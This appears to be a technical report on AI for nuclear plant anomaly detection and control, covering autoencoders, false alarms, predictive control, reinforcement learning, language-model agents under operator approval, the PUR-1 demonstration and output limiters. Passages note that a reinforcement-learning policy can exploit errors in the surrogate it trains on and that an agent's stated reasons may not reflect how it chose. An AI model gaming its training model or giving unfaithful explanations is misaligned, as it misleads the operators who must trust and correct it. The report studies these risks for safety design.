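An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Developers train it on normal data alone, so it reconstructs familiar patterns well but usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. This suits nuclear plants, which have years of normal recordings and very few of faults. The input is typically a short window of several signals. For example, six signals sampled once per second for 20 seconds give 120 numbers.

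A common measure of the reconstruction error is the mean squared error:

E = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², with an alarm when E > T

N is the number of values in the window, xᵢ is a measured value and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it. The symbol Σ means adding the squared differences over the whole window. Developers set the threshold, T, from the errors that normal data produce.

Villarreal and colleagues at the NRC trained an autoencoder on four hours of simulated data from a boiling water reactor running steadily at full power. The autoencoder's seven inputs were reactor power and the flow and seal pressures of two recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. They first set the alarm threshold T at its largest error on the training data. Normal operation still caused alarms, so they doubled T.

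With the higher threshold, the detector found all 27 simulated pump faults, taking 7.4 seconds on average, but the slowest detections took more than 40 seconds. In the earlier example, the power reduction has to begin within 15 seconds of a feedwater pump failing, so a detector with a good average could still be too slow. Small faults also produced small errors, so raising the threshold T to prevent false alarms makes those faults harder to find.

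The team then simulated a leak in a heat-exchanger tube, which the detector could not distinguish from normal operation. None of the seven signals carried enough information about the leak, so no threshold would have helped. The developers had determined which faults the detector could find when they chose its inputs, before training.

### Tests with real reactor data

In *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) trained an autoencoder on about 14 hours (50,000 seconds) of normal operation at PUR-1, covering ten runs from startup to shutdown. Its six inputs were readings from four radiation monitors and two measures of the neutron level. They added two attention mechanisms, parts of a network that assign weights to its inputs. One weights the six signals, and the other weights individual seconds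 within each signal. They used these weights, instead of the reconstruction error, to identify which monitor was wrong and when.

The anomalies in the test data were all artificial. The researchers altered one normal 300-second recording in three ways: a slow drift in one monitor, a 50-second spike in one monitor, and overlapping spikes in all four. The weights correctly identified the altered monitors each time. On the single spike, the model misclassified the first three seconds and the last two. The paper reports this as 95 per cent accuracy, although five misclassified seconds out of the spike's 50 would be 90 per cent. It gives no false-alarm rate, so the result can't show whether operators would find the detector acceptable.

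During the overlapping spikes, the altered pool monitor at one point read slightly high while the neutron count was also high. The model, which is designed to use one signal to explain another, treated the false reading as normal. A real sensor fault that coincided with a rise in power could escape detection in the same way.

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026) studied real but minor anomalies. At the start of each operating cycle of SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor in South Africa, staff push copper wires into the core by hand and run the reactor at about 1 per cent power. They then measure how radioactive each wire has become at 180 points, which gives a profile of the neutron level from bottom to top. A badly inserted wire distorts the profile, which could mislead anyone who relies on it.

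The study used 368 real profiles from four of the reactor's fuel assemblies, covering 92 cycles from 2009 to 2024. Experts judged 91 of the profiles abnormal. The team trained a separate autoencoder for each assembly on 51 to 66 normal profiles. They weighted errors near the ends of the wire up to three times as heavily as other errors, because bad insertion shows up there.

The team scored the detectors on precision, the share of alarms that were real, and recall, the share of real anomalies that caused an alarm. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

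| Assembly | Position in core | Abnormal profiles out of 92 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D5 | Centre | 25 | 0.889 | 0.727 | 0.800 |
| E6 | Centre | 16 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 0.696 |
| B3 | Edge | 19 | 0.692 | 0.562 | 0.621 |
| H3 | Edge | 31 | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0.579 |

At H3 the detector missed half of the abnormal profiles. Fewer neutrons reach the edge of the core, so the wires there give fewer counts and noisier profiles. These scores are probably too high, because the team used the experts' labels to choose the threshold with the best F1. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the experts found a few of the misclassified profiles hard to judge.

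By comparison, Kgolobe and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder that scored 100 per cent on simulated power-plant data without noise and about 95 per cent with it. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of real data, but it is a reason to distrust near-perfect scores from simulators. Neither the PUR-1 nor the SAFARI-1 study tested a detector on a real fault in the plant itself. The SAFARI-1 anomalies were errors in a manual measurement, which the team looked for in stored records with no time pressure.

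### A failed sensor or a failing plant

An alarm shows that the readings are no longer consistent with each other, which can happen when nothing is wrong with the plant. In the leak example, a flowmeter that reads 0.6 kilograms a second too high adds 0.1 to the cumulative sum each second after the allowance is subtracted, and so triggers an alarm in about 25 minutes without a leak. A false alarm takes some of the operators' time if the detector only informs them, but an AI function that acts on the detector's output may move a valve in response to a leak that doesn't exist.

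The best clue to whether an anomaly is a sensor fault or a process fault is how many other readings agree. A sensor fault at first changes one reading without affecting the plant, while a process fault changes several physically related readings. A leak, unlike a faulty flowmeter, lowers the level in the make-up tank. If the water escapes inside the containment building, it also raises the humidity there and collects in the sump. In an industrial example from *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), one signal went flat and stopped tracking another as it normally did, which pointed to a broken sensor. In a second case, high vibration suggested an unbalanced rotor. Both diagnoses needed someone who understood the machine.

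Learned models can obscure this clue, because one bad reading spoils the predictions for other sensors. If a model uses pressure to estimate temperature and flow, a faulty pressure sensor can make all three instruments look wrong. In *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation*, Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (2013) developed a method for separating the real fault from the apparent faults it causes, using a power plant model as their example. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) describes a common shortcut, which is to compare how much each sensor contributes to the total residual. The sensor that contributes most is a good one to check first, but its large contribution doesn't prove that it failed.

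A sensor fault can also become a process disturbance as well over time. In *OperAItor* (2026), researchers introduced a bias into a pressure sensor in a chemical process. The monitor confirmed a fault within a minute, because the pressure no longer matched the other readings. About half an hour later, a second statistic, which measures how far the process has moved from its usual state, also rose, because the control system had been acting on the false pressure. The system sometimes confused biased pressure readings with a restricted vent, since the two look similar at first.

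Operating plants have had some success detecting faults in both sensors and equipment. American plants adopted learned models partly to avoid needless calibration, since fewer than 5 per cent of the instruments that technicians calibrated by hand needed correction. The NRC reported in 2006 that one such system at Palo Verde in Arizona had detected a failed temperature sensor in the coolant circuit and a failing seal on a coolant pump.

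### False alarms over a year

A detector that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year. If it wrongly raises an alarm in one normal second in a million, that gives about 32 false alarms. With one real event a year, and assuming the detector catches it, only 1 alarm in 33 is real, or about 3 per cent. In general:

share of alarms that are real = R ÷ (R + N × f)

R is the number of real events detected in a year, N is the number of decisions made in normal conditions, and f is the false-positive rate, the chance of an alarm at each of those decisions.

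| False-positive rate per decision | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,154 | 0.03% |
| 1 in a million | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3 | 76% |

A detector that classified 95 per cent of normal seconds correctly would raise 1.6 million false alarms a year. A short test can't show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough, because four hours of normal data contain only about 14,000 decisions, too few to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

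In *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2021) report that monitoring centres, with their current tools, typically have tens to hundreds of flagged anomalies waiting for someone to examine them. They name false positives as a primary cause of the backlog. Some come from overly narrow settings and others from missing inputs that would have explained the odd reading. Herttuainen (2026) lists high false-positive rates among the main obstacles to using learned detectors in industrial control systems generally.

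Persistence rules are the usual remedy, but they are much less effective when a detector's errors are not independent. Suppose a detector is wrong in one normal second in 100. If its errors are independent, the chance of three wrong seconds in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the cause of an error, such as a passing disturbance or a sticking sensor, usually lasts into the next second. If each wrong second has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 in 1,000. To reduce that to one in a million, the rule would have to require 89 consecutive seconds, which would be acceptable for the slow leak but too long for the failed pump.

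Overlapping windows cause the same trouble. The PUR-1 detector looks at the last 20 seconds of data and moves forward one second at a time, so each window shares 19 seconds with the one before. A single bad reading therefore appears in 20 consecutive windows, and a rule that requires ten consecutive alarms may not filter it out. Bad readings are common. A detector at Argonne National Laboratory uses 31 sensors on a liquid-sodium test loop. The US National Association of Manufacturers' *Machine Learning Could Solve Nuclear Reactor Problem* notes that this detector raises an alert whenever a spike crosses its threshold, although not every spike is an anomaly.

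Correlation between errors means that operators face fewer separate alarms than the yearly total suggests. If the seconds wrongly flagged as anomalous come in bursts of about ten, the 32 in the table amount to three or four alarms. Developers should therefore report false alarms per year of operation, counted as operators would experience them, alongside the rate per decision.

### Where detectors fail

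Many of these weaknesses come from a shortage of fault data. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a set of shared test problems for machine learning in nuclear engineering, deliberately keeps its datasets small because real nuclear data is often scarce and expensive to obtain. Plants keep written reports of equipment problems, and Farber and colleagues considered using them to label sensor recordings as normal or abnormal. But staff may write a report days after a fault began, which leaves the earliest signs labelled as normal. A model trained on those labels would learn to ignore the signs that an early-warning system most needs to detect.

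Developers often use simulators to make up for the shortage. The simulated pump faults in the NRC study began instantly, and the data lacked the noise and irregular timing that the team expected from a real plant. *FactoryNet* (2026) shows how much such differences can matter, though for industrial robots. It rates detectors by the chance that a faulty recording gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector trained on an uncalibrated simulator got 0.61 when it used real motor current to detect a change in the load on a robot arm. After the researchers adjusted the simulator to match that fault, the result rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. The gain didn't carry over to a second robot, and the adjustment required real examples of the fault, which reactor operators seldom have for the faults that worry them most.

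Even normal data is scarce for startups, shutdowns and power changes, because most nuclear plants spend nearly all their time at full power. Yun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, expect false alarms or missed detections in these conditions. They reused features learned at full power to improve detection during power changes. This worked better than two other ways of transferring what a model had learned, but only on synthetic data. An AI function that responds to an anomaly by lowering power moves the plant into conditions for which its detector has the least training data. Later sections cover runtime monitors, which can check for unfamiliar conditions, and gradual changes after installation, which need separate attention.

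A plausible explanation can make a wrong alarm more convincing. The NRC team paired its detector with a second model that assigned each anomaly to one of six known pump faults, and this model classified all 27 test faults correctly. But it has no "none of these" option, so if a different kind of fault set off the detector, the model would still give operators one of the six names. When the team added the heat-exchanger leak as a seventh option, performance fell because the inputs still didn't describe the leak.

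The PUR-1 attention weights have a similar problem. In one 20-second window, the researchers altered one monitor for the whole period, a second for about half of it and a third for four seconds. The weights were 1.91, 1.17 and 1.62, respectively. An operator who took the weights as a measure of how long each monitor had been wrong would conclude that the third had been wrong for longer than the second.

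Other methods explain an alarm after the detector has raised it. One of the most popular, SHAP, compares the alarm with a sample of background data to estimate how much each input contributed. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) cites earlier research that found the explanation can vary with the random choice of that sample. Developers can test for this by repeating the explanation with different samples and by inserting faults with a known source. If the explanation identifies a different sensor from one run to the next, operators should not see it, and no AI function should use it to choose a valve.

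## Choosing and carrying out the response

Identifying the likely cause of an alarm is only the first step in responding to it. The AI function then has to predict how the plant will develop, choose one of its permitted actions, send the command, and check that the plant responded. Engineers can use a learned model for all of these steps, or for one of them with fixed rules for the rest.

### From alarm to confirmed action

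Diagnosis narrows down the possible causes but often leaves several. If the measured feedwater flow is falling, the pump may be wearing out, a valve may be drifting shut, or the flowmeter may be wrong. Lowering reactor power is tolerable in all three cases, whereas starting the standby pump helps mainly if the first pump is at fault. Software can take an action that suits every remaining cause without waiting for an exact diagnosis. To isolate a leak, however, it must choose which valve to close. If a model gives a 90 per cent probability that the leak is behind a particular valve, and its probabilities are accurate, that valve will be the wrong one in one case out of ten.

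The next step is to predict what each available action would do, including doing nothing. Detailed physics simulations are usually too slow for this. Simulating the PUR-1 research reactor typically takes 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and water flow. Researchers therefore run the slow simulation many times in advance and train a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, on the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes a learned model that takes an average of 0.06 seconds to forecast the course of a steam generator tube rupture, a leak from the reactor's coolant circuit into the steam side. It also describes a team that forecast the fuel's centre temperature under every possible control strategy, with an estimate of the uncertainty, and then picked the best strategy.

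A surrogate can match its simulator much better than it matches the reactor. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 2,500 simulations to predict neutron levels throughout the core. Its predictions differed on average by 3.62 per cent from the simulator's and by 17.81 per cent from measurements taken with gold foils at the edge of the core. Anyone judging a response system should ask how closely its surrogate matches measurements from the reactor.

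In a design for PUR-1 that Chatzidakis (2026) presented at a review of American microreactor research, fixed rules first limit which control actions the software may consider. A learned model then forecasts the result of each permitted action, and a scoring system ranks the actions using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. The software takes the highest-scoring action, excluding any that the model predicts would exceed a safety constraint. This order is sensible, but the exclusion depends on the forecast being right.

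After an AI function sends a command, it needs to check that the equipment moved. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open after the control system had signalled it to close. The light on the control panel showed the signal, not the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. The function also needs to check that the plant then follows the forecast. If power is supposed to fall steadily from 100 to 60 per cent over 90 seconds, it should be near 87 per cent after 30. If it is still at 97, the function should abandon its plan and switch to a fallback that engineers chose in advance.

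The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), an American research project, covers most of this sequence. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that combines diagnosis, forecasting, assessment of strategies and a check for discrepancies, and gives its recommendations to operators. Its developers tested it during a loss of coolant flow on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor that ran in Idaho until 1994. Its recommendations kept the fuel below the temperature limit as long as conditions resembled those in its training data. The test covered only one type of accident in one simulated reactor, so it does not establish a success rate.

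### Fixed procedures in code

Plants keep written procedures for many anomalies, and programmers can turn a procedure into a finite state machine. Such a program is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state only when a stated condition is met. For the failed feedwater pump described earlier, the states might be "normal", "reducing power" and "holding at 60 per cent". The program would leave "normal" only if a pump stopped while power was above 60 per cent.

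In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) planned the controls of a small reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was never built. They wanted to automate its startup and shutdown, and chose state machines mainly because industry had an established record of using them, from robotics to self-driving cars. State machines are also easy to test, because testers can list every state and every permitted move between states, then check them one by one. They acknowledged that algorithms that search for the best sequence of actions assess a situation more realistically. But industry had used such algorithms very little, which made them a risk to a project with a tight schedule, so the design only reserved a place for them in its top layer.

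Fixed procedures require someone to foresee each situation. Ten faults that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and a procedure written for one fault may be wrong when a second is present. When no procedure covers the situation, the program can only stop, call an operator or request a trip. That is often acceptable, and anyone proposing a more complicated system should explain why it isn't acceptable in their case.

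### Model predictive control

Model predictive control plans ahead with a model of the plant. At each step, it calculates the best sequence of commands for a limited period, called the horizon. It carries out only the first command, measures the plant again and makes a new plan. A simple version for reactor power chooses the commands u₀, u₁, … , uₙ₋₁ that

minimise Σ [ (Pₖ − R)² + λ(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)² ]

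subject to:

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), the model of how the plant changes from one step to the next
- Pₖ ≤ Pₘₐₓ, a limit on power
- Lₖ ≥ Lₘᵢₙ, a limit on water level
- |uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ d, a limit on how far the equipment may move in one step

The index k counts the steps up to the horizon, n. Pₖ is the predicted power, R the target power and Lₖ the predicted water level. The state, xₖ, contains all the information about the plant that the model needs, and uₖ is the command, such as a control rod position. The first part of the sum penalises missing the target, the second penalises large movements, and λ sets the balance between them. The limits are separate constraints, so the controller may not break one to follow the target more closely.

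In the example of the failed feedwater pump, the steam generators held 24 seconds' worth of water above the trip setpoint, and the 90-second reduction to 60 per cent power used 18 seconds' worth. Starting the reduction 20 seconds late would use another 8, for a total of 26, so no permitted sequence of commands would satisfy the limits and the calculation would have no solution. Designers have to decide beforehand what happens when there is no solution. In this case, the controller can keep lowering power while the protection system trips the reactor.

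Replanning helps when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the remaining pump supplies only 55 per cent of full flow, not 60. A fixed power reduction to 60 per cent would leave a small permanent shortfall, and the reactor would trip about two minutes after the pump failed, even if the reduction began at once. A predictive controller can detect that the water level is falling faster than predicted, correct its estimate of the flow, and continue reducing power to 55 per cent. That uses 22.8 of the 24 seconds' worth of water and narrowly avoids the trip.

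Engineers have studied the method for use in power reactors for years, mostly to handle changes in electricity demand. Péni and Szederkényi designed a controller for the main coolant circuit at Hungary's Paks plant that handles hard limits on the commands and the state of the plant. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022), from Argonne National Laboratory, takes a related approach for a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The control system's upper layer enforces limits during routine power changes, and the researchers altered the limits partway through to show that the system could adapt.

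Computing speed is the main practical obstacle, because the controller has to solve the whole problem again at every step. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) addresses this for a full-scale model of a pressurised water reactor, where simulating the plant takes most of the computing time. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) uses behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate the solutions of a slower method. Its controller plans 30 minutes ahead when to add boron to the coolant or dilute it, but a human operator carries out those actions. The method is therefore suited to advising operators as well as to automatic control.

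A learned model can also replace the plant model f, but then the limits apply only to the learned model's predictions. Grosvenor and colleagues avoid this in their microreactor simulation by planning with simplified physics equations. In their proposed design for real use, the controller may rely on those equations only within a certified range of conditions, and the final physics check described earlier still applies.

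### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions, to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many runs. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. To keep power near a target, developers might set the reward to minus the size of the error and subtract a large penalty whenever power exceeds a limit.

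That penalty does not guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit, because training maximises the average score. Suppose a bold policy scores 0.5 more per run than a cautious one before penalties, but breaks a limit in 1 run in 10,000. A penalty of 1,000 lowers its average score by only 0.1 per run, so training favours the bold policy. With a penalty of 10,000, training favours the cautious one, but only if violations occur during training. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has a 37 per cent chance of never occurring in 10,000 runs, and a penalty that is never applied has no effect on the policy. Even a policy with a perfect training record may break the limit in conditions it has not met before, so something outside the policy has to enforce any limit that must hold.

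The main advantages of reinforcement learning are speed and flexibility. The slow computation is done during training, so a trained policy can calculate an action almost at once. Nobody has to write down the right response to each situation. Microreactor developers are interested because they need to keep operating costs low. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) studies its use in turning control drums so that power follows demand. Control drums are cylinders at the edge of the core that absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on which side faces the fuel.

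*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used two learning algorithms to find control drum positions that would keep the chain reaction steady and the power even across six parts of the core as the fuel aged. It trained the policies on a neural network that imitated a detailed simulation, which is faster than using the simulation itself, but a policy can learn to exploit the network's errors.

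At the University of New Mexico, the nuclear research institute ISNPS trained networks to start up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor, then installed them in a programmable logic controller, a standard industrial computer. The networks placed the control rods to within 1.6 per cent of their target positions in training and to within 0.7 per cent when running on the controller. These networks outperformed others that the same project had trained by supervised learning. The result shows that a learned policy can run on ordinary plant hardware. As in the other two microreactor studies, the task was normal operation rather than responding to a fault.

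The chemical industry has gone further. In 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning system had run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days. Conventional controllers had not been able to control the column, so experienced staff had set the valves by hand. The plant adopted the system permanently the following year. Yokogawa has since shared its experience with the nuclear industry in a talk on autonomous operation, part of a conference session listed in NRC's *The Future of Nuclear*.

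The case is good evidence that a learned policy can control real industrial equipment for weeks. It is weaker evidence about rare faults, which are unlikely to occur in 35 days of production. Control errors are also less serious in a distillation column than in a reactor. A column that drifts off target usually wastes product and steam, and it does not keep producing heat for days after shutdown, as a reactor does.

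### Language-model agents

A language model is a system trained on text that generates text in reply. It becomes an agent when it can also use software tools, such as one that moves a control rod. It is attractive for plant operation because it can read procedures written for people, apply them to situations nobody programmed it to handle, and explain its plan in ordinary language.

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a simulator of a small pressurised water reactor. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes their system, in which fixed limits trigger the alarm and the GPT-4o agent writes a plan that includes reasons, risks and a way to undo it. The agent carries out the plan only after an operator approves it.

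The institute's next version, described in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026), adds two checks before the agent carries out a plan. The first tests whether each step is feasible, for example whether the valve it needs is working, and the second tests whether the step is safe. If a step fails a check, the agent rewrites that part of the plan and submits it to both checks again. The safety check applies fixed rules and then uses a language model to assess the sequence as a whole. The rules can reliably block clear violations, but the second model may miss the same errors as the one that wrote the plan.

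Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned a procedure into a graph of 99 connected points. Their agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could choose from 25 types of action. Their software records every proposal, including those it rejects, along with the state of the simulated plant beforehand. They treat the agent's stated reasons only as supporting information, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

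In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead trained their own small language model to write control-rod commands. They judged it by the power a reactor simulator reached rather than by how closely its commands resembled the examples.

| Study | Simulated task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A control rod too low; reactor power at 102 per cent | 10 successes in 10 runs for each |
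| Kim and colleagues | Equipment out of order; unstable plant conditions | The agent revised its plan both times; no success rate |
| Park and colleagues | Two valid and four deliberately invalid actions | The software accepted the valid ones and blocked the rest |
| Lee and colleagues | A single change of power in normal conditions | Within 1 per cent of the target in 92 per cent of runs |

The perfect scores of Han and colleagues are less impressive than they look. An operator created each fault by hand, one at a time, and the researchers set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so the ten runs were close to one run repeated ten times. A fixed rule could have handled both faults. A run counted as a success if the steps happened in the right order and the agent closed the incident. The software had no separate stage for rereading the instruments to check whether the action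 had worked, which the researchers acknowledge and plan to add.

The approval step can also fail, because the operator replies in ordinary language and a language model classifies the reply as yes, no or a question. If an operator types "fine, but wait for the pump", a misreading could start the action early. A physical button or a fixed form of words would remove that risk.

Park and colleagues' software blocked a request to trip the reactor, which the current step of the procedure did not call for. The researchers had submitted the request deliberately, and the software worked as intended. In a real plant, though, designers would have to consider trip requests separately from other blocked actions. An unnecessary trip is costly and disturbs the plant, but blocking a necessary one could be much worse if the protection system also failed. It would be better to pass such a request to the operators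 at once than only to record it.

Lee and colleagues tested their model in 2,000 simulated runs at each stage of training. With 1,000 training examples, it came within 1 per cent of the target power in 6 per cent of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92 per cent of runs and never missed by more than 10 per cent. The researchers say they have not tested faulty sensors or abnormal conditions, and they present the model as one component among other safeguards. They also criticise reinforcement learning, arguing that nobody can simulate every unusual case in advance. The same objection applies to their own model, which learned entirely from simulated examples.

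Outside the nuclear industry, *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) proposes trying each corrective action in a simulation first. One agent suggests an action, a second checks the simulated result, and a third sends the problem back with comments if the result is poor. A separate system handles predefined emergency procedures, including shutdown. This loop suits slow faults because each attempt takes time.

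Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current one would probably write better plans. But a better model would not fix a missing check on the plant's response or an ambiguous approval, because these are faults in the design around the model.

### The PUR-1 demonstration

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue University, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that they had adjusted the power of a real reactor remotely and automatically, first with a conventional controller and then with reinforcement learning. The laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a real-time link between high-performance computers in Idaho, the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana, and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The work built on a digital twin (a model updated with live data from its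 reactor) that the laboratory had demonstrated with Idaho State University in 2023, according to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026).

The team began with a digital control loop. The usual kind, and one of those available in the PUR-1 twin, is a PID controller, which calculates its command from the error e, the gap between target and measured power:

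u = a·e + b·(sum of past errors) + c·(rate of change of e)

The constants a, b and c set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, a persistent error and a growing error. Once the loop worked, the team added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions from Idaho to move an auxiliary control rod, which smoothed out small fluctuations and held power steady. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout and could override anything the remote system did.

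Theos and colleagues describe the Purdue equipment that makes this arrangement possible. The auxiliary rod is part of a separate testbed, which sits in the reactor pool and has its own controller. The rod holds neutron-absorbing indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves it to make small changes in the chain reaction. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and the twin can send commands only to the testbed. A bad command could therefore disturb the reactor slightly but could not reach the reactor's own control rods or protection system.

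The same paper reports measurements of the twin's performance, though not from the July run. The reactor's control system works in one-second cycles. Encrypted communication took about 390 milliseconds, leaving 610 for calculation and display. The power calculations stayed within that time, but the three-dimensional display of neutron levels sometimes overran. The team also twice ran the reactor from shutdown to 10 per cent power, up to 65 per cent and back down. Over these runs, the twin's power predictions differed from the measured values by 9.2 per cent on average.

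An error of that size matters because the twin's controller uses predictions to keep within limits on power, on how fast power changes, and on how strongly the rod may push the chain reaction up. If such a controller at a power plant planned a rise to 100 per cent power, and real power came out 9.2 per cent above the prediction, the plant would reach about 109 per cent, a typical trip setpoint. Measurements every second would correct much of the error, but designers would still have to set the controller's limits below the real ones to allow for the rest.

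The demonstration shows that a learned policy can move real equipment in a working reactor over a long-distance link, with independent protection left intact. It provides little evidence about a power plant, because PUR-1 produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, about 300,000 times less than a large power reactor. Theos and colleagues cite experiments in which the water near the top of PUR-1's pool warmed by about 0.2 °C an hour. At a power plant, fuel temperature changes within seconds, which in turn affects the chain reaction, and decay heat can melt the core if cooling fails. PUR-1's decay heat after a shutdown is less than the heat from an electric kettle, and the pool absorbs it without pumps.

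The task was also far easier than responding to an anomaly. The policy moved one small rod to hold one quantity steady, and it did not have to diagnose a fault or choose between different kinds of action. Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how closely the system held power, how long it ran, or how the learned policy compared with the ordinary control loop. That last comparison would be the most useful, since conventional controllers have held reactors at steady power for decades.

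### China's ADANES plans

In Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the most ambitious published plan, an AI architecture for its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a *China Daily* report that lists the architecture's five layers: shared data, models based on physics, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". Together they are meant to cover the system's whole life, from design to operation and maintenance.

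ADANES is a type of nuclear plant, though Zaremba presents it as an AI system that changes the safety logic of reactors. In this design, a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction without them, so switching off the accelerator stops the reaction. That safety advantage comes from physics and would exist without AI, though the core would still need cooling afterwards.

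The published description does not specify which equipment AI would control or which actions it could take without approval, and it includes no test results. The fifth layer would also face difficulty with some regulators if its models keep learning in service, since Britain's ONR excluded such models from its trials. Zaremba reports that China is developing a national platform for engineering verification of ADANES, which could eventually supply the missing evidence.

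## Limiting what the AI can do to the plant

Engineers can connect a learned model to plant equipment without trusting it completely if simpler equipment around it limits the harm from a wrong output. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that no method exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail. Confidence may therefore have to come from the surrounding architecture.

In a typical design, a limiter first holds each of the model's commands within a fixed range and rate of change. A separate runtime monitor can block the command and pass control to a simple fallback controller. If that also fails, the protection system trips the reactor using its own measurements.

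### Limits on range and rate

Adelard describes several ways to limit a model's output. The output format can allow only certain values, conventional software can cap the command, or a mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. A mechanical stop is the easiest to justify because no software error can move it.

Suppose an AI function adjusts the feedwater flow in the earlier example, where the steam generators hold enough water above the trip setpoint for 24 seconds of boiling at full power. If the function wrongly shut off all the feedwater, the reactor would trip after 24 seconds. Now suppose a limiter lets the function change the flow by at most 5 per cent of full flow, and no faster than 0.1 percentage points a second. If the function wrongly cut the flow as far and as fast as the limiter allows, the flow would take 50 seconds to fall by 5 per cent, which would use 1.25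 seconds' worth of the water. The remaining 22.75 seconds' worth would last 22.75 ÷ 0.05 = 455 seconds, so the reactor would trip after 505 seconds, or more than eight minutes, even if nothing else corrected the error. An operator who needs 90 seconds to respond would have time to take over.

Limits on individual outputs are not enough if some combinations are dangerous. Adelard wants designers to show that every combination within the limits is safe, which is practical only when there are few outputs. The US NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. If the AI function's worst command is no worse than a malfunction that analysts have already studied, the existing protection covers it.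 But a function that can operate control rods, feedwater valves and boron pumps together could cause a combination that nobody has analysed.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was an automatic function that had too much authority and acted on one faulty sensor. It used fixed logic, not machine learning. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

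Boeing at first let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. During development, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds, raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS then relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The limit applied to each activation instead of the total movement, so if the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

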